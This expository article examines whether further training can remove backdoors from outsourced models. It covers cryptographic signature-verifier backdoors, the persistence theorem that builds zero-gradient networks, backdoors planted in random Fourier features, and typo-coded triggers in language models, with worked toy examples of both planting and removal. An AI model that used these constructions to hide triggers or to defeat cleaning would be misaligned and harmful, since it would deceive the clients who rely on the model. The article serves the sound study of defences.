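# The limits of removing machine-learning backdoors by further training

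## Backdoors, outsourced training and the idea of cleaning a model

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden behaviour that a malicious trainer has built in and that appears only on inputs prepared in a secret way. The trigger is the pattern or change in the input that switches the behaviour on. On all other inputs the model works as its owner expects, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. Backdoors became a practical worry because few organisations train large models from scratch. Instead, they hire a company to do the training, or they download a finished model and adapt it. In both cases, the client uses a model produced by an outside party, the trainer. A client who suspects a backdoor but cannot find one can train the model a little more on trusted data, hoping to remove the hidden behaviour. Whether this works depends heavily on what the attacker could tamper with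 and what resources the client has.

### Weights, loss and one step of gradient descent

A neural network is a function containing a great many adjustable numbers, its weights. The architecture fixes how the network combines those weights with an input: how many layers there are, which units feed which, what each unit computes. Training normally leaves the architecture alone and sets the weights. The trainer picks a loss, a single number that measures how far the network's answers fall from the right ones over a set of labelled examples, and then changes the weights to make that number smaller. The gradient lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight alone went up slightly. Gradient descent moves each weight a small distance in the opposite direction:

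new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

A toy loan model has one weight, w = 0.2, which multiplies an applicant's income score x. A positive result means approval. One past customer had x = 2 and repaid the loan, so the right answer is 1, but the model outputs 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. With half the squared error as the loss, the loss is ½ × (0.4 − 1)² = 0.18 and the gradient is (0.4 − 1) × 2 = −1.2. At a learning rate of 0.1, one step raises the weight to 0.32. The output for this customer becomes 0.64 and the loss falls to about 0.065.

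Real training repeats this step many times and adjusts a very large number of weights. Fine-tuning is the same procedure, but it starts from an already trained network and uses a smaller dataset and usually a lower learning rate. Gradient-based cleaning is any such further training that a client does to try to remove a backdoor. Theoretical papers also call it post-processing.

### The bank and its loan classifier

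*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022), which gave the study of backdoors a cryptographic basis, contains the best-known illustration. A bank hires a company, "Snoogle", to train a classifier that takes an applicant's name, age, income, address and requested sum and outputs a decision. The bank tests the classifier on labelled applications it has held back and counts the mistakes. This gives a good estimate of how the classifier behaves on typical applications, but almost no information about rare ones. Snoogle may have arranged for a tiny alteration, say to the last digits of the requested sum, to always produce an approval, and may sell the recipe to applicants. If one ordinary application in a million happened to carry the right digits, a test on ten thousand applications would have about a 1% chance of including even one, and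 a single odd approval would look like any other error.

Formally, a backdoor consists of two procedures. The first trains the classifier and outputs a backdoor key, the secret information needed to turn an ordinary input into a triggered one. The second takes an input x and the key and returns a new input x′, within a fixed small distance of x, on which the classifier's answer flips. Ordinary models also make errors on some slightly changed inputs, called adversarial examples, but anyone may find and exploit those, while exploiting a backdoor requires the key.

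Whether a client can detect a backdoor depends on what the client may inspect. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient test that only queries the model can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. It is white-box undetectable if this holds even for tests that can read all the weights. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in a security parameter, which is roughly the size of the problem. A test cannot tell the two models apart if its probability of raising the alarm differs between them by an amount that shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in that parameter. Goldwasser and colleagues constructed backdoors of both kinds, the white-box kind only for certain simple networks, assuming that particular cryptographic problems are hard.

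Inspection cannot reveal such a backdoor. The client therefore needs mitigation without detection, which is a procedure that makes the model's answers safe without determining whether the model has a backdoor.

### What the attacker controls

The weakest attacker can only contribute some of the training data. *SCR* (2026), a method for finding poisoned images in a data set, assumes an attacker who can alter some of the images, and sometimes their labels, but cannot control the model or the training process. In that setting, the client may be doing the training and can remove suspicious examples beforehand.

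In the threat model of *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), a malicious trainer controls the whole training run and may add any data, change any setting or write the weights by hand. The client fixes the architecture and accepts the model only if its accuracy on private test data reaches an agreed level. *Plato's Form* (2026), which deals with language models fine-tuned by a hostile provider, adds that the attacker anticipates the defence and designs around it. This matters for cleaning because a trainer can try out the client's fine-tuning in advance and deliver a backdoor that survived it, which someone who only contributes data cannot do.

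An attacker who controls the architecture can build in a backdoor that survives retraining, because gradient descent changes only the weights. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) built a detector for a small checkerboard pattern into an image classifier, with a direct connection from the raw image to a later layer. They then reset all the weights to random values and trained the network on a data set of faces. This removed backdoors stored in the weights, but with the architectural backdoor, accuracy still dropped to the level of guessing whenever the checkerboard was present. The attacker must design the backdoor with some care, however, because in some of their designs the newly trained weights cancelled out the detector.

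Finally, an attacker may control only the random numbers, which looks like the smallest of these powers. Training starts from randomly drawn weights, and some methods leave part of that draw unchanged. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a trainer who runs exactly the client's algorithm on the client's data, and tampers only with the draw, can still plant a white-box undetectable backdoor, the hardest kind to find, in certain networks. Proof that Snoogle ran the right program on the right data may therefore not make a bank any safer unless it also covers the randomness. The US standards agency NIST (2025) lists the random number generator among the source code that an attacker might modify.

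### What the client has

Most research assumes the client has some clean data, meaning correctly labelled or benign examples with no trigger. This is usually a small set from the same distribution as the training data, and the client is usually also given full access to the weights, as in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025). Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, object that many methods require clean training data itself, which someone who downloads a public model rarely has. *TARE* (2026), a paper on measuring what backdoor defences cost, identifies the amount of clean data as the controlling variable. It also reports a flaw in its own set-up. The client's clean images were exactly the ones whose labels the attacker had flipped, now with the correct labels restored, and a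 real client would be very unlikely to pick those.

A clean reference model would help, since the client could compare its behaviour with that of the outsourced model. But Liu, Xie and Srivastava (2017), in *Neural Trojans*, pointed out that the client has no such model because they lack the means to build the network alone. Abad and colleagues nevertheless found that defences commonly require auxiliary models, which often need training from scratch.

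A backdoor is easier to remove if the client has the trigger. The client can add the trigger to clean inputs, label them correctly and fine-tune the model on them. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) did this with an approximate trigger reconstructed from the suspect model, an image classifier adapted from the image-and-text model CLIP. A small number of gradient steps cut the attack's success below 10% and kept accuracy on clean images within 1% of the original. But a reconstruction method that found triggers in backdoored models and none in clean ones would also be a detection test, so no efficient method of that kind can work against a white-box undetectable backdoor.

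Some clients have only the model, with no clean examples, triggered examples or substitute data. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) presents a detection method for this setting. Such a client can look for a backdoor, but cannot fine-tune the model without first obtaining or generating data on which to compute a loss.

### The hope and the reason to doubt it

Goldwasser and colleagues describe the client's hope that a few iterations of gradient descent on the delivered classifier will disrupt an undetectable backdoor, and that this will take many fewer iterations than learning did. If cleaning took as much computation as training, the client might as well have trained the model. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) reports that fine-tuning AlexNet, an image network, finished within an hour, whereas training it from scratch could take more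 than six days.

The toy loan model shows how a backdoor can survive further training. The backdoored version has a second weight, v = 5, which multiplies a feature t that equals 1 when the requested sum ends in the secret digits and 0 otherwise. The gradient for v is the error times t, and t is always 0 in the client's clean data, so v stays at 5 however long the client trains. After the step worked out above, an applicant with x = −3 scores 0.32 × (−3) = −0.96 and is refused. If the requested sum ends in the secret digits, the score is −0.96 + 5 = 4.04 and the loan is approved. In general, the loss on clean data contains no term for triggered inputs, so a model can have the lowest possible loss whatever it outputs when the trigger appears.

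The toy model makes the client's task harder in one respect, because it reserves a weight for the backdoor. *Fine-Pruning*, by Liu and colleagues, reports something similar in real networks, where some backdoors relied on units that stayed inactive on clean inputs and so had gradients near zero. But the paper also describes backdoored networks in which the same units handled both clean inputs and the backdoor. Fine-tuning those networks on clean data necessarily changed weights that the backdoor needed. Training on clean data can therefore break a backdoor, but only as a side effect, since the loss being lowered does not measure the backdoor.

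An attacker who trains the model will try to keep fine-tuning from removing the backdoor. Liu and colleagues reasoned that the attacker, who chooses the weights from which fine-tuning starts, needs a starting point near a minimum of the clean loss at which the backdoor is still intact. They could not rule out that such points exist, and Goldwasser and colleagues later proved that a trainer free to enlarge the network somewhat can deliver one where the gradient is exactly zero. As a last resort against backdoors stored in weights, the client can add random noise to the weights before fine-tuning. Enough noise must eventually destroy the backdoor, because in the limit this amounts to training from scratch, but the client then loses the saving from outsourcing the training.

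### Attack success and clean accuracy

Researchers evaluate a cleaning method with two measures, which are only informative together. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the model gets right. If the attacker wants loans approved, a classifier that refuses every applicant has an attack success rate of zero but is useless to the bank. High clean accuracy doesn't show that the backdoor is gone, because the backdoored model had it before cleaning.

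Papers on backdoor defences surprisingly often omit attack success or clean accuracy. Abad and colleagues found that about 65% of the defences published at AI conferences reported attack success but only about 48% reported clean accuracy; at security conferences the figures were about 80% and 39%. Their own experiments suggest that these omissions can hide serious failures. On ImageNet-1K, a collection of over a million images in a thousand classes, every defence they tested except Metasift either left attack success high or drove clean accuracy to nearly zero. Metasift operates before training begins, so a client who receives a finished model cannot use it.

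Even a clean model will sometimes give the attacker's preferred answer on a triggered input by mistake, so cleaning need not reduce the attack success rate to zero. With ten equally likely classes, guessing would produce that answer 10% of the time. A backdoor survives cleaning if its measured success rate stays above the clean model's false-alarm rate after a stated amount of further training.

### Early history, 2017 to 2018

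The early experiments used networks that are small by present standards, but they set the pattern for later work. NIST credits BadNets with the first backdoor poisoning attack. Gu and colleagues trained a traffic-sign classifier that labelled more than 90% of stop signs carrying a particular sticker as "speed limit", while its average accuracy on clean signs stayed within three percentage points of an honest model's. When they retrained its final layers on Swedish signs, the trigger still lowered accuracy from 74.9% to 61.6%, compared with a fall from 72.7% to 70.2% in an honest model retrained the same way. Leaving the earlier layers untouched favoured the backdoor. The same year, in *Neural Trojans*, Liu and colleagues continued training a backdoored digit recogniser on legitimate data. The trigger's success rate dropped from over 99% to under 6%, while clean accuracy fell from 98% to 96%.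 In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu and colleagues later tried fine-tuning on three backdoors. Attack success fell from 100% to 0% in face recognition, from 77% to 44% in speech recognition, and only from 99% to 92% on traffic signs. Deleting the least active units before fine-tuning reduced attack success to 2% in speech recognition and 29% on traffic signs.

### Proofs and measurements

Results still vary. *TARE* reports that one benchmark's fine-tuning procedure left an average attack success rate of 0.015 on the benchmark's own backdoors, but 0.369 on a set installed for the paper. In *You Are the Trigger* (2026), the trigger is a particular person's voice. Fine-tuning on clean speech left an attack success rate of at most 2.3% in the speech recogniser Whisper-medium, but reduced the average only from 46.5% to 32.5% in a multimodal system.

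Evidence on whether a client can remove a backdoor by further training comes from mathematical proofs and from experiments. The proofs establish what must happen under stated assumptions about the network, the attacker and the training. Some favour the attacker and others the client. In the proofs, a backdoored model is persistent if the gradient of the loss with respect to its weights is exactly zero, so gradient descent does not change them. Experiments on image classifiers and language models test whether particular backdoors survive a particular amount of training.

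## A proof that gradient descent can leave a backdoor untouched

The backdoor in the toy loan model survives training because the secret digits never occur in the client's clean data. But a client who reads the weights will find v = 5 and the feature it multiplies, and can work out the digits. The client can then easily train the backdoor away by adding those digits to correctly labelled examples. Goldwasser and colleagues prevented this by replacing the secret digits with a digital signature. A client may know exactly which condition activates their backdoor and still be unable to produce an input that meets it. They argue informally that gradient descent cannot remove such a backdoor. Their more general theorem on zero gradients applies to any neural network.

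### Digital signatures

A digital signature is a string of bits that shows who approved a message. The signer first generates two matching keys, a secret signing key and a public verification key. With the signing key, the signer can compute a signature σ for any message m. Anyone can then use the verification key to check whether σ is a valid signature of m.

A forger who lacks the signing key may request signatures on as many messages of their choice as they like. Even then, they must have only a negligible chance of producing a new valid message-signature pair, including a second signature for a message the signer has already signed. Valid pairs are a tiny share of all possible pairs, and only the signing key gives an efficient way to find one. Cryptographers can build such schemes from any one-way function, a function that is easy to compute but hard to invert. Nobody has proved that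 one-way functions exist, though much of modern cryptography depends on them.

### A classifier with a verifier beside it

Goldwasser and colleagues introduce their construction with a simple checksum. The trainer divides the input's coordinates into n groups and picks a random bit for each group, which sets whether the group must contain an odd or even number of non-negative values. An input passes if every group meets its requirement. A given input passes with probability 2⁻ⁿ, about one in a million for n = 20, but anyone who knows the bits can make any input pass by flipping the sign of at most one value in each group. This version has the same weakness as the secret digits, because the client can read the bits in the network.

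The signature version treats part of the input as a message and another part as a candidate signature. An input has the form x = (w, y, σ), where w is the bulk of the input, y is a single bit and σ takes up n bits. If h is the honest classifier, the backdoored classifier h̃ works as follows:

h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise

The network contains the verification key, and the backdoor key is the signing key. In the bank's case, w would be the applicant's details, and the signature σ could be stored in the least significant digits of several fields. Snoogle signs the details together with the approval bit and tells the applicant which digits to enter. This changes at most n + 1 bits of the application.

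The honest and backdoored classifiers can differ only on inputs that carry a valid signature. Finding such an input would mean forging a signature, which no efficient procedure can do if the signature scheme is secure. Reading the weights does not help the client find one, because a secure scheme must be secure even against a forger who knows the verification key. The backdoor is therefore black-box undetectable, and the backdoored model has practically the same clean accuracy as the honest one.

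Seeing the backdoor in use does not help either. Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor non-replicable if access to triggered inputs doesn't improve anyone's chance of making new ones. In their proof, an observer collects many triggered inputs and then produces another input that fools the model. If the new input carries a valid signature, the observer has forged it, which the signature scheme prevents. If it does not, the observer didn't need the real examples, because they could have generated their own pair of keys, put their verification key into the model and signed as many practice examples as they wanted.

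The verifier also has to be a neural network. Goldwasser and colleagues build it from threshold units, which output 1 if a weighted sum of their inputs reaches a set value and 0 otherwise. Layers of these units can reproduce any circuit of logic gates. To keep the verifier shallow, the signer includes a full transcript of the verification computation in the signature. The network then checks every step of the transcript in parallel and accepts only if all the checks pass. The depth of the backdoored network is the larger of the original network's depth and a fixed constant. For certain signatures based on lattice problems, that constant is four, so a network that is already at least four layers deep gains no depth.

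### Why the gradient vanishes

A client can train only on inputs that it has or can make. It cannot make a valid signature, so the verifier rejects every example in its training set. Goldwasser and colleagues observe that on such inputs the verifier always computes a negative number before its last step. If that step is a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, the verifier outputs zero, and a slight change to any weight inside it leaves the output at zero. The derivatives of the loss with respect to all those weights are therefore zero. The same holds if the last step is a threshold.

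A small verifier with four checks shows the arithmetic. Each check c₁ to c₄ equals 1 if the input passes it and 0 if not. The loan model now computes

score = w·x + a·ReLU(k₁c₁ + k₂c₂ + k₃c₃ + k₄c₄ − b)

with w = 0.2 as before, a = 20, all four k equal to 1, and b = 3.5. Say that the application of the past customer with x = 2 happens to pass two checks. The sum inside the ReLU is 2 − 3.5 = −1.5, the ReLU outputs zero, and the score is 0.4, just as in the honest model. The error of −0.6 and the gradient of −1.2 for w are also the same. The gradients for the new weights are:

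- for k₁, error × a × slope of the ReLU × c₁ = −0.6 × 20 × 0 × c₁ = 0
- for a, error × output of the ReLU = −0.6 × 0 = 0

An application that passed three checks would give the same zeros, because 3 − 3.5 is still negative. One step again raises w to 0.32 and leaves a, b and every k unchanged. The applicant with x = −3 still scores −0.96 and is refused. With a valid signature, the same applicant passes all four checks, the ReLU outputs 0.5, and the score becomes −0.96 + 20 × 0.5 = 9.04.

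This argument is stronger than the one about secret digits. It holds for any training data that the client can efficiently produce, including random inputs and inputs designed to expose a backdoor, and for any loss that compares outputs with labels. The rest of the model trains normally, so the client sees the loss fall and has no reason to suspect that part of the network is not changing.

The argument needs an activation that is exactly flat below zero. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) points out that modern architectures increasingly use alternatives to the ReLU, such as the SiLU, a smooth curve of similar shape. The slope of the SiLU at −1.5 is about −0.04, so the verifier's weights in the toy model would start to move. An attacker restricted to such activations would have to push the sum far enough below zero to make the slope negligible.

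### Joining weights and known triggers

Goldwasser and colleagues present the vanishing gradient as an intuition about "most natural instantiations" of their construction, and they leave some weights out of it. The weights that carry the classifier's own answer to the output, after the point where the verifier's output is added, are active on every clean input. Fine-tuning will change them, and so change the score that the verifier's contribution must outweigh. In the toy model, a valid signature adds 10 to the score. If fine-tuning lowered a rejected applicant's score from −6 to −12, the signature would no longer secure the loan. The guarantee is therefore incomplete, but fine-tuning is still not a dependable way to clean a model, because an attacker can leave a wider margin.

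A known triggered input is far more useful to the client. The paper does not work through this case, but the toy model shows it. Suppose the bank obtains one signed application with x = −3, labels it −1 for refusal, and trains the delivered model on it. The score is 0.2 × (−3) + 10 = 9.4, so the error is 10.4. The ReLU is on its sloping side, and the gradient for each k is 10.4 × 20 = 208. Even at a learning rate of 0.001, one step lowers each k from 1 to 0.792 and raises b from 3.5 to 3.708. Four passed checks then give 3.168 − 3.708 = −0.54, so the ReLU outputs zero. This closes the backdoor to every signature, because they all pass through the same final unit. If the verifier ended in a threshold instead, the gradient would not reach k or b, but it would still reach a, and repeated steps would shrink a until a signature no longer changed the decision.

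In their conference paper, Goldwasser and colleagues state that undetectability and non-replicability together keep users from reverse-engineering the backdoor, even for defensive purposes. This is true of making new triggered inputs, but removing the backdoor may take only one existing triggered input. Every applicant who used the backdoor left such an input, a signed application, in the bank's files. If the loan went unpaid, the record also has the right label. This kind of persistence therefore protects an attacker only until the first triggered inputs enter the training data. A bank that fine-tunes on last year's outcomes might close the backdoor without learning that it existed.

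### The persistence theorem

The theorem puts the idea on a formal footing and drops the signatures altogether. Definition 5.6 of the paper concerns a network N with weights **w** and a loss ℓ, regarded as a function of those weights. The network is ℓ-persistent to gradient descent if

∇ℓ(**w**) = 0

where ∇ℓ(**w**) stands for the gradient of the loss. Goldwasser and colleagues gloss this condition as a locally optimal choice of weights. Strictly, a zero gradient only means that gradient descent has no direction to follow, and better weights may exist elsewhere.

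Theorem 5.7 then states that for every neural network N, of size |N| and depth d, there is a network N′ with these properties:

- N′(x) = N(x) for every input x
- N′ is ℓ-persistent for every loss ℓ
- N′ has size O(|N|), meaning at most a constant multiple of |N|, and depth d + 1

The trainer can also construct N′ from N in time proportional to the size of N. The statement applies to networks with or without backdoors, and an attacker would apply the construction to a network that already has one. Since N′ has the same output as N on every input, it has the same backdoor and the same accuracy.

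The construction borrows a basic idea from error correction, which is to store things three times. The trainer places three identical copies of N side by side, all reading the same input. One new unit in an extra layer takes the copies' answers v₁, v₂ and v₃, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if

1·v₁ + 1·v₂ + 1·v₃ ≥ 3/2

The construction takes a majority vote among three copies of a network. If the original network has 1,000 weights in five layers, the new one has 3,004 weights in six layers, because the vote adds a layer with three coefficients and a threshold.

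To prove persistence, Goldwasser and colleagues show that changing any one weight, with the others held fixed, never changes the output. Suppose first that the weight belongs to one of the copies. However much it changes, it can affect the answer of that copy only. The other two copies still agree, and the vote comes out as before:

| Answer of N | Copies with a wrong answer | Sum of votes | Reaches 3/2? | Answer of N′ |
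|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 3 | yes | 1 |
| 1 | one | 2 | yes | 1 |
| 0 | one | 1 | no | 0 |
| 0 | none | 0 | no | 0 |

Now suppose the weight belongs to the voting unit. The copies are intact, so their votes are all 1 or all 0, and the sum is 3 or 0. Any threshold strictly between 0 and 3 separates the two cases, so moving the threshold slightly from 3/2 has no effect. If one coefficient changes from 1 to some value c, the weighted sum is still 0 when the votes are all 0, and it becomes 2 + c when they are all 1, which reaches 3/2 as long as c is at least −1/2.

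The derivative of the output with respect to each weight is therefore zero on every input. By the chain rule, the derivative of a loss with respect to a weight is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, multiplied by the derivative of the output with respect to the weight. The second factor is always zero, so the gradient of the loss is also zero. If a client instead estimates the gradient by changing each weight slightly and measuring the output, rounding errors will not produce a spurious gradient, because any change smaller than 3/2 leaves the output the same.

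### How far the theorem reaches

Several limits follow from the statement and the proof, although Goldwasser and colleagues do not discuss them. The first is that even a single copy of a threshold network has a zero gradient almost everywhere. The output of a threshold unit jumps at one point and is constant everywhere else, so a small change in a weight has no effect unless the weighted sum lies exactly at the jump. This is why plain gradient descent cannot train such networks. The vote among copies handles the exceptional points and larger changes to the weights. A client could bypass both the threshold units and the vote by treating each step as a slope when computing gradients, a common technique for training networks with discrete units. The theorem does not apply to this technique because the resulting numbers are not the true gradient.

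The claim about "every loss" also needs a qualification, because the chain-rule step assumes that the loss depends on the weights only through the network's outputs. Many training recipes add a penalty on the weights, such as λ/2 times the sum of their squares, which has gradient λw for a weight w. With a learning rate of 0.1 and λ = 0.01, this penalty multiplies each penalised weight by 0.999 at every step. If it applies equally to the thresholds, the network's outputs don't change, because both sides of each comparison shrink together. But trainers often exempt thresholds and similar constants. The voting coefficients then fall below one half after 693 steps, so even three votes of 1 add up to less than the threshold of 3/2, and the network outputs 0 for every input. Units in earlier layers have the same imbalance and may fail sooner.

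Adding a penalty that shrinks the weights removes the backdoor but also ruins the classifier. In an ordinary network, the gradient of the loss on the data counteracts the penalty on useful weights. Here that gradient is zero, so the weights keep shrinking, and gradient descent on the data cannot restore the classifier afterwards.

A client can notice a wholly persistent network without knowing the theorem. A bank that tried to adapt such a model to a new kind of loan would see exactly the same training loss after every step, which does not happen with ordinary, honestly trained networks. The bank would not know whether the model had a backdoor, but it would have good reason to send it back. The theorem's construction therefore works best against a client who runs a cleaning procedure without checking its effect. The informal argument is unproven, but it describes a greater danger, because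 only the verifier is frozen and the client can successfully fine-tune the rest of the network.

Both results require the trainer to add something to the network. Under the BadNets threat model, the client fixes the architecture, so three parallel copies and an extra layer would visibly violate the client's specification. A verifier might fit inside a fixed architecture that had spare units, but the trainer would have to set the weights of those units by hand. Both results also concern gradient descent on the delivered network, so neither covers a client who uses that network only to label data for training a new one.

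### Reading the network

The signature backdoor can be removed without any training. Goldwasser and colleagues concede that someone who has the model may be able to tell that it contains a backdoor, and that they did not try to hide the signature scheme. Eggen and colleagues describe the verification logic as explicit in the weights and easy to discover by inspection. A client who finds it can cut the connection between the verifier and the output, which removes the backdoor and leaves the classifier as it was. The client can do this without being able to produce a triggered input.

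Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, used obfuscation to hide the verifier. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that nobody can make sense of its code, while the program behaves the same and runs at comparable speed. Goldwasser and colleagues had doubted that indistinguishability obfuscation, the strongest form for which cryptographers have candidate constructions, would be enough to make a backdoor white-box undetectable. Kalavasis and colleagues changed what counts as a normal model by assuming that honest trainers obfuscate too, perhaps to protect trade secrets or private training data. Each trainer converts the finished network into a circuit of logic gates, obfuscates the circuit and converts it back into a network. If indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions both exist, a malicious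 trainer can add a white-box undetectable and non-replicable backdoor before the obfuscation step.

They extend the idea to language models, where there are no low-order digits to hold a key. Instead they assume some method of hiding a code in a prompt, such as a pattern of deliberate typos. They prove that this version is white-box undetectable but leave open whether it is non-replicable.

Obfuscation would also stop a frozen network from being evidence of a backdoor. If the conversion back into a network uses threshold units, as in the construction by Goldwasser and colleagues, the gradient is zero almost everywhere in both honest and backdoored models, so the client cannot fine-tune either kind. Kalavasis and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, and they describe their constructions as purely theoretical. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues,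 2026) still calls this form of obfuscation impractical. For now, then, a client can find any signature backdoor it might realistically receive by reading the network.

### Cryptographic circuits in working networks

Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025) built the most direct implementation, described in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*. They attached a signature verifier to ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, and hid the message and signature in the least significant bits of the pixels. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the clean model's accuracy was 92.26% and the backdoored model's was 92.29% on images without a valid signature. With a valid signature, the backdoored model's accuracy fell to 0.80%. On ImageNet it fell from 80.11% to 1.03%. The trigger had no effect if the message and signature were placed even one pixel off.

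The method also had practical drawbacks. The 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image can hold a 512-bit Ed25519 signature, but not the roughly 19,000-bit signature of Dilithium2, a scheme designed to resist quantum computers. On ImageNet, extracting the longer signature took up to 25.8 times as long as classifying the image, and a client could measure that delay without inspecting the model.

Ngo and colleagues did not fine-tune the backdoored classifier, but they offer a short proof about a watermark built in the same way, which an owner could use to show that a model is theirs. They assume that fine-tuning changes the classifier but not the verifier, and conclude that the watermark survives. This is true but close to a restatement of the design, because the verifier is a separate block of conventional code with no trainable weights for gradient descent to change. The verifier resembles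 the architectural backdoors of Bober-Irizar and colleagues more than a behaviour stored in weights. Ngo and colleagues acknowledge that the watermark gives no protection against someone who trains a copy on the model's predictions.

A NIST simulation shows how much depends on whether such a backdoor is in the code or in the weights. In *Interactive Simulations of Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bajcsy and Bros (2024) used networks of at most 64 units to sort points in a plane into two classes. They added a checksum to the code of the ReLU units, which flipped the sign of a unit's output when the digits of its input added up to a secret value. In one example, moving a point by less than 2 × 10⁻⁸ changed its classification from "blue" to "orange", with high confidence in both cases.

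When Bajcsy and Bros added the checksum to the code after training and passed on the code and weights together, the backdoor worked. When they trained with the checksum in place and passed on only the weights, to run on clean code, the backdoor failed. The network had not learned the checksum, which has no derivative for gradient descent to use, and training with it was unstable. Gradient descent is evidently as poor at installing a cryptographic condition as the persistence argument expects it to be at removing one. The result suggests that clients have a cheaper remedy than fine-tuning, because loading the delivered weights into code from a trusted source removes any backdoor that exists only in the code.

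That remedy fails if the attacker has built cryptography into the weights, as Draguns and colleagues did in 2024 for transformers, the architecture behind most language models. As Eggen and colleagues describe it, they compiled cryptographic functions into transformer modules, and no efficient algorithm can elicit the hidden behaviour even with full access to the weights. A client therefore cannot collect triggered examples for fine-tuning. The result falls short of white-box undetectability, so the client may still be able to tell that something is hidden in the model. It also concerns only the search for inputs, and does not by itself guarantee that every weight in the modules has a zero gradient on clean text.

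The implementations by Ngo and colleagues and by Bajcsy and Bros, and the theory of Kalavasis and colleagues, include no test of fine-tuning a delivered network with a signature verifier in its weights. The claim that such a backdoor survives cleaning rests on the argument about gradients, which assumes that the client cannot find an input that the verifier accepts.

That assumption may be less safe in a real network than in theory. Signature schemes are secure for strings of bits, but a network computes with real numbers and accepts inputs other than 0 and 1. *Deep Neural Cryptography* (Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues, 2026) addresses this mismatch, with secret backdoors among its intended uses. An earlier conference talk, *How to Securely Implement Cryptography in Deep Neural Networks* (Real World Crypto, 2025), presented an attack that breaks the natural ReLU versions of block ciphers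 in time proportional to the size of the problem. The attack does not carry over directly, because signature verifiers, unlike block ciphers, contain no secret key. But a carelessly built verifier might output a positive number for some in-between input that contains no valid signature. A client who found such an input could train on it, and the gradient would no longer be zero. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest reading each bit from the sign of a real number, which removes the in-between values before verification starts.

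## Backdoors planted in a model's random starting values

Gradient descent cannot alter a signature verifier, but a client who reads the weights can find and remove it. A client cannot find the white-box undetectable backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues this way, even with the training data and the random numbers. The trainer plants them by tampering only with the network's random starting values. In the networks that the proofs cover, the backdoor is in starting values that training never changes.

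### Flipping every feature at once

The main example uses random Fourier features, a method that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007. The network has one hidden layer, which computes m features of the input. For each feature, the algorithm draws a random vector g, whose entries come from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1), and a random number b between 0 and 1. The feature is

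φ(x) = cos(2π(g·x + b))

where g·x multiplies matching entries of g and x and adds up the results. The algorithm then learns one weight per feature, and the classifier's answer is the sign of w₁φ₁(x) + … + wₘφₘ(x). The hidden layer keeps its random values throughout.

A malicious trainer first picks a secret vector k, which is the backdoor key and has few non-zero entries. They then draw every g from a slightly different distribution, under which g·k almost always lands very close to half an odd number, such as 0.5, 1.5 or −2.5. To use the backdoor, someone adds k to the input. This turns the angle inside each cosine by half a circle, plus some number of full circles, and half a circle reverses the sign:

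φ(x + k) = cos(2π(g·x + b) + 2π g·k) ≈ −cos(2π(g·x + b)) = −φ(x)

Vectors drawn in this way lie in thin parallel layers, which cryptographers call "Gaussian pancakes", but the layers are visible only along the direction of k. An efficient test that could tell these vectors from ordinary Gaussian ones could also be used to solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard. Some encryption meant to resist quantum computers is based on these problems.

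The consequence for cleaning follows directly. If every feature changes sign, so does any weighted sum of the features:

w₁φ₁(x + k) + … + wₘφₘ(x + k) ≈ −(w₁φ₁(x) + … + wₘφₘ(x))

This holds for all weights, so retraining the last layer cannot remove the backdoor. A loan model with three features shows the arithmetic for one applicant:

| Feature | g·x + b | φ(x) | g·k | φ(x + k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
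| 1 | 0.10 | 0.809 | 0.5 | −0.809 |
| 2 | 0.30 | −0.309 | 1.5 | 0.309 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.951 | −2.5 | −0.951 |

With weights of −0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, the applicant scores −0.545 and the bank refuses the loan. Adding the trigger k changes the score to 0.545, and the bank approves it. Suppose the bank then retrains the last layer, and the weights become 0.2, 0.9 and −0.4. The applicant now scores −0.497 without the trigger and 0.497 with it.

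Training the last layer on correctly labelled triggered examples would not help either, although one such example could be enough to close a signature backdoor. The bank wants the same answer for x and x + k, but no choice of weights gives it. A triggered example is still useful if the bank also has the original application. The bank can subtract one from the other to get k, then check whether g·k is close to half an odd number for every feature. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who learns k can also trigger the backdoor on any input.

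If the last layer also adds a constant c to the weighted sum S, the trigger changes the score from S + c to −S + c. When c is positive, the trigger still turns every refusal into an approval. When c is negative, applicants whose S lies between c and −c are refused with or without the trigger.

### The margin condition

The products g·k are only close to half an odd number, so each feature flips only approximately. If each product is off by at most 0.001, each feature is off by at most 2π × 0.001, or about 0.006. With the first set of weights above, the score is then off by at most 0.0075. An applicant whose score is further from zero than that still gets the opposite answer.

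The proof assumes a general version of this condition, namely that the last layer's weight vector has length 1 and the score of every valid input is at least m⁻ᵃ in size, for some constant a. The trainer then makes the error in g·k smaller than d⁻ᵇ, where d is the number of input entries and b is greater than a + 10. The resulting error in the score is at most about √m × d⁻ᵇ, which is too small to change the sign. If only some inputs meet the condition, the backdoor still works on those. Retraining could defeat the backdoor only by pushing scores extremely close to zero, where ordinary adversarial examples would be easy to find anyway.

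### When training reaches the hidden layer

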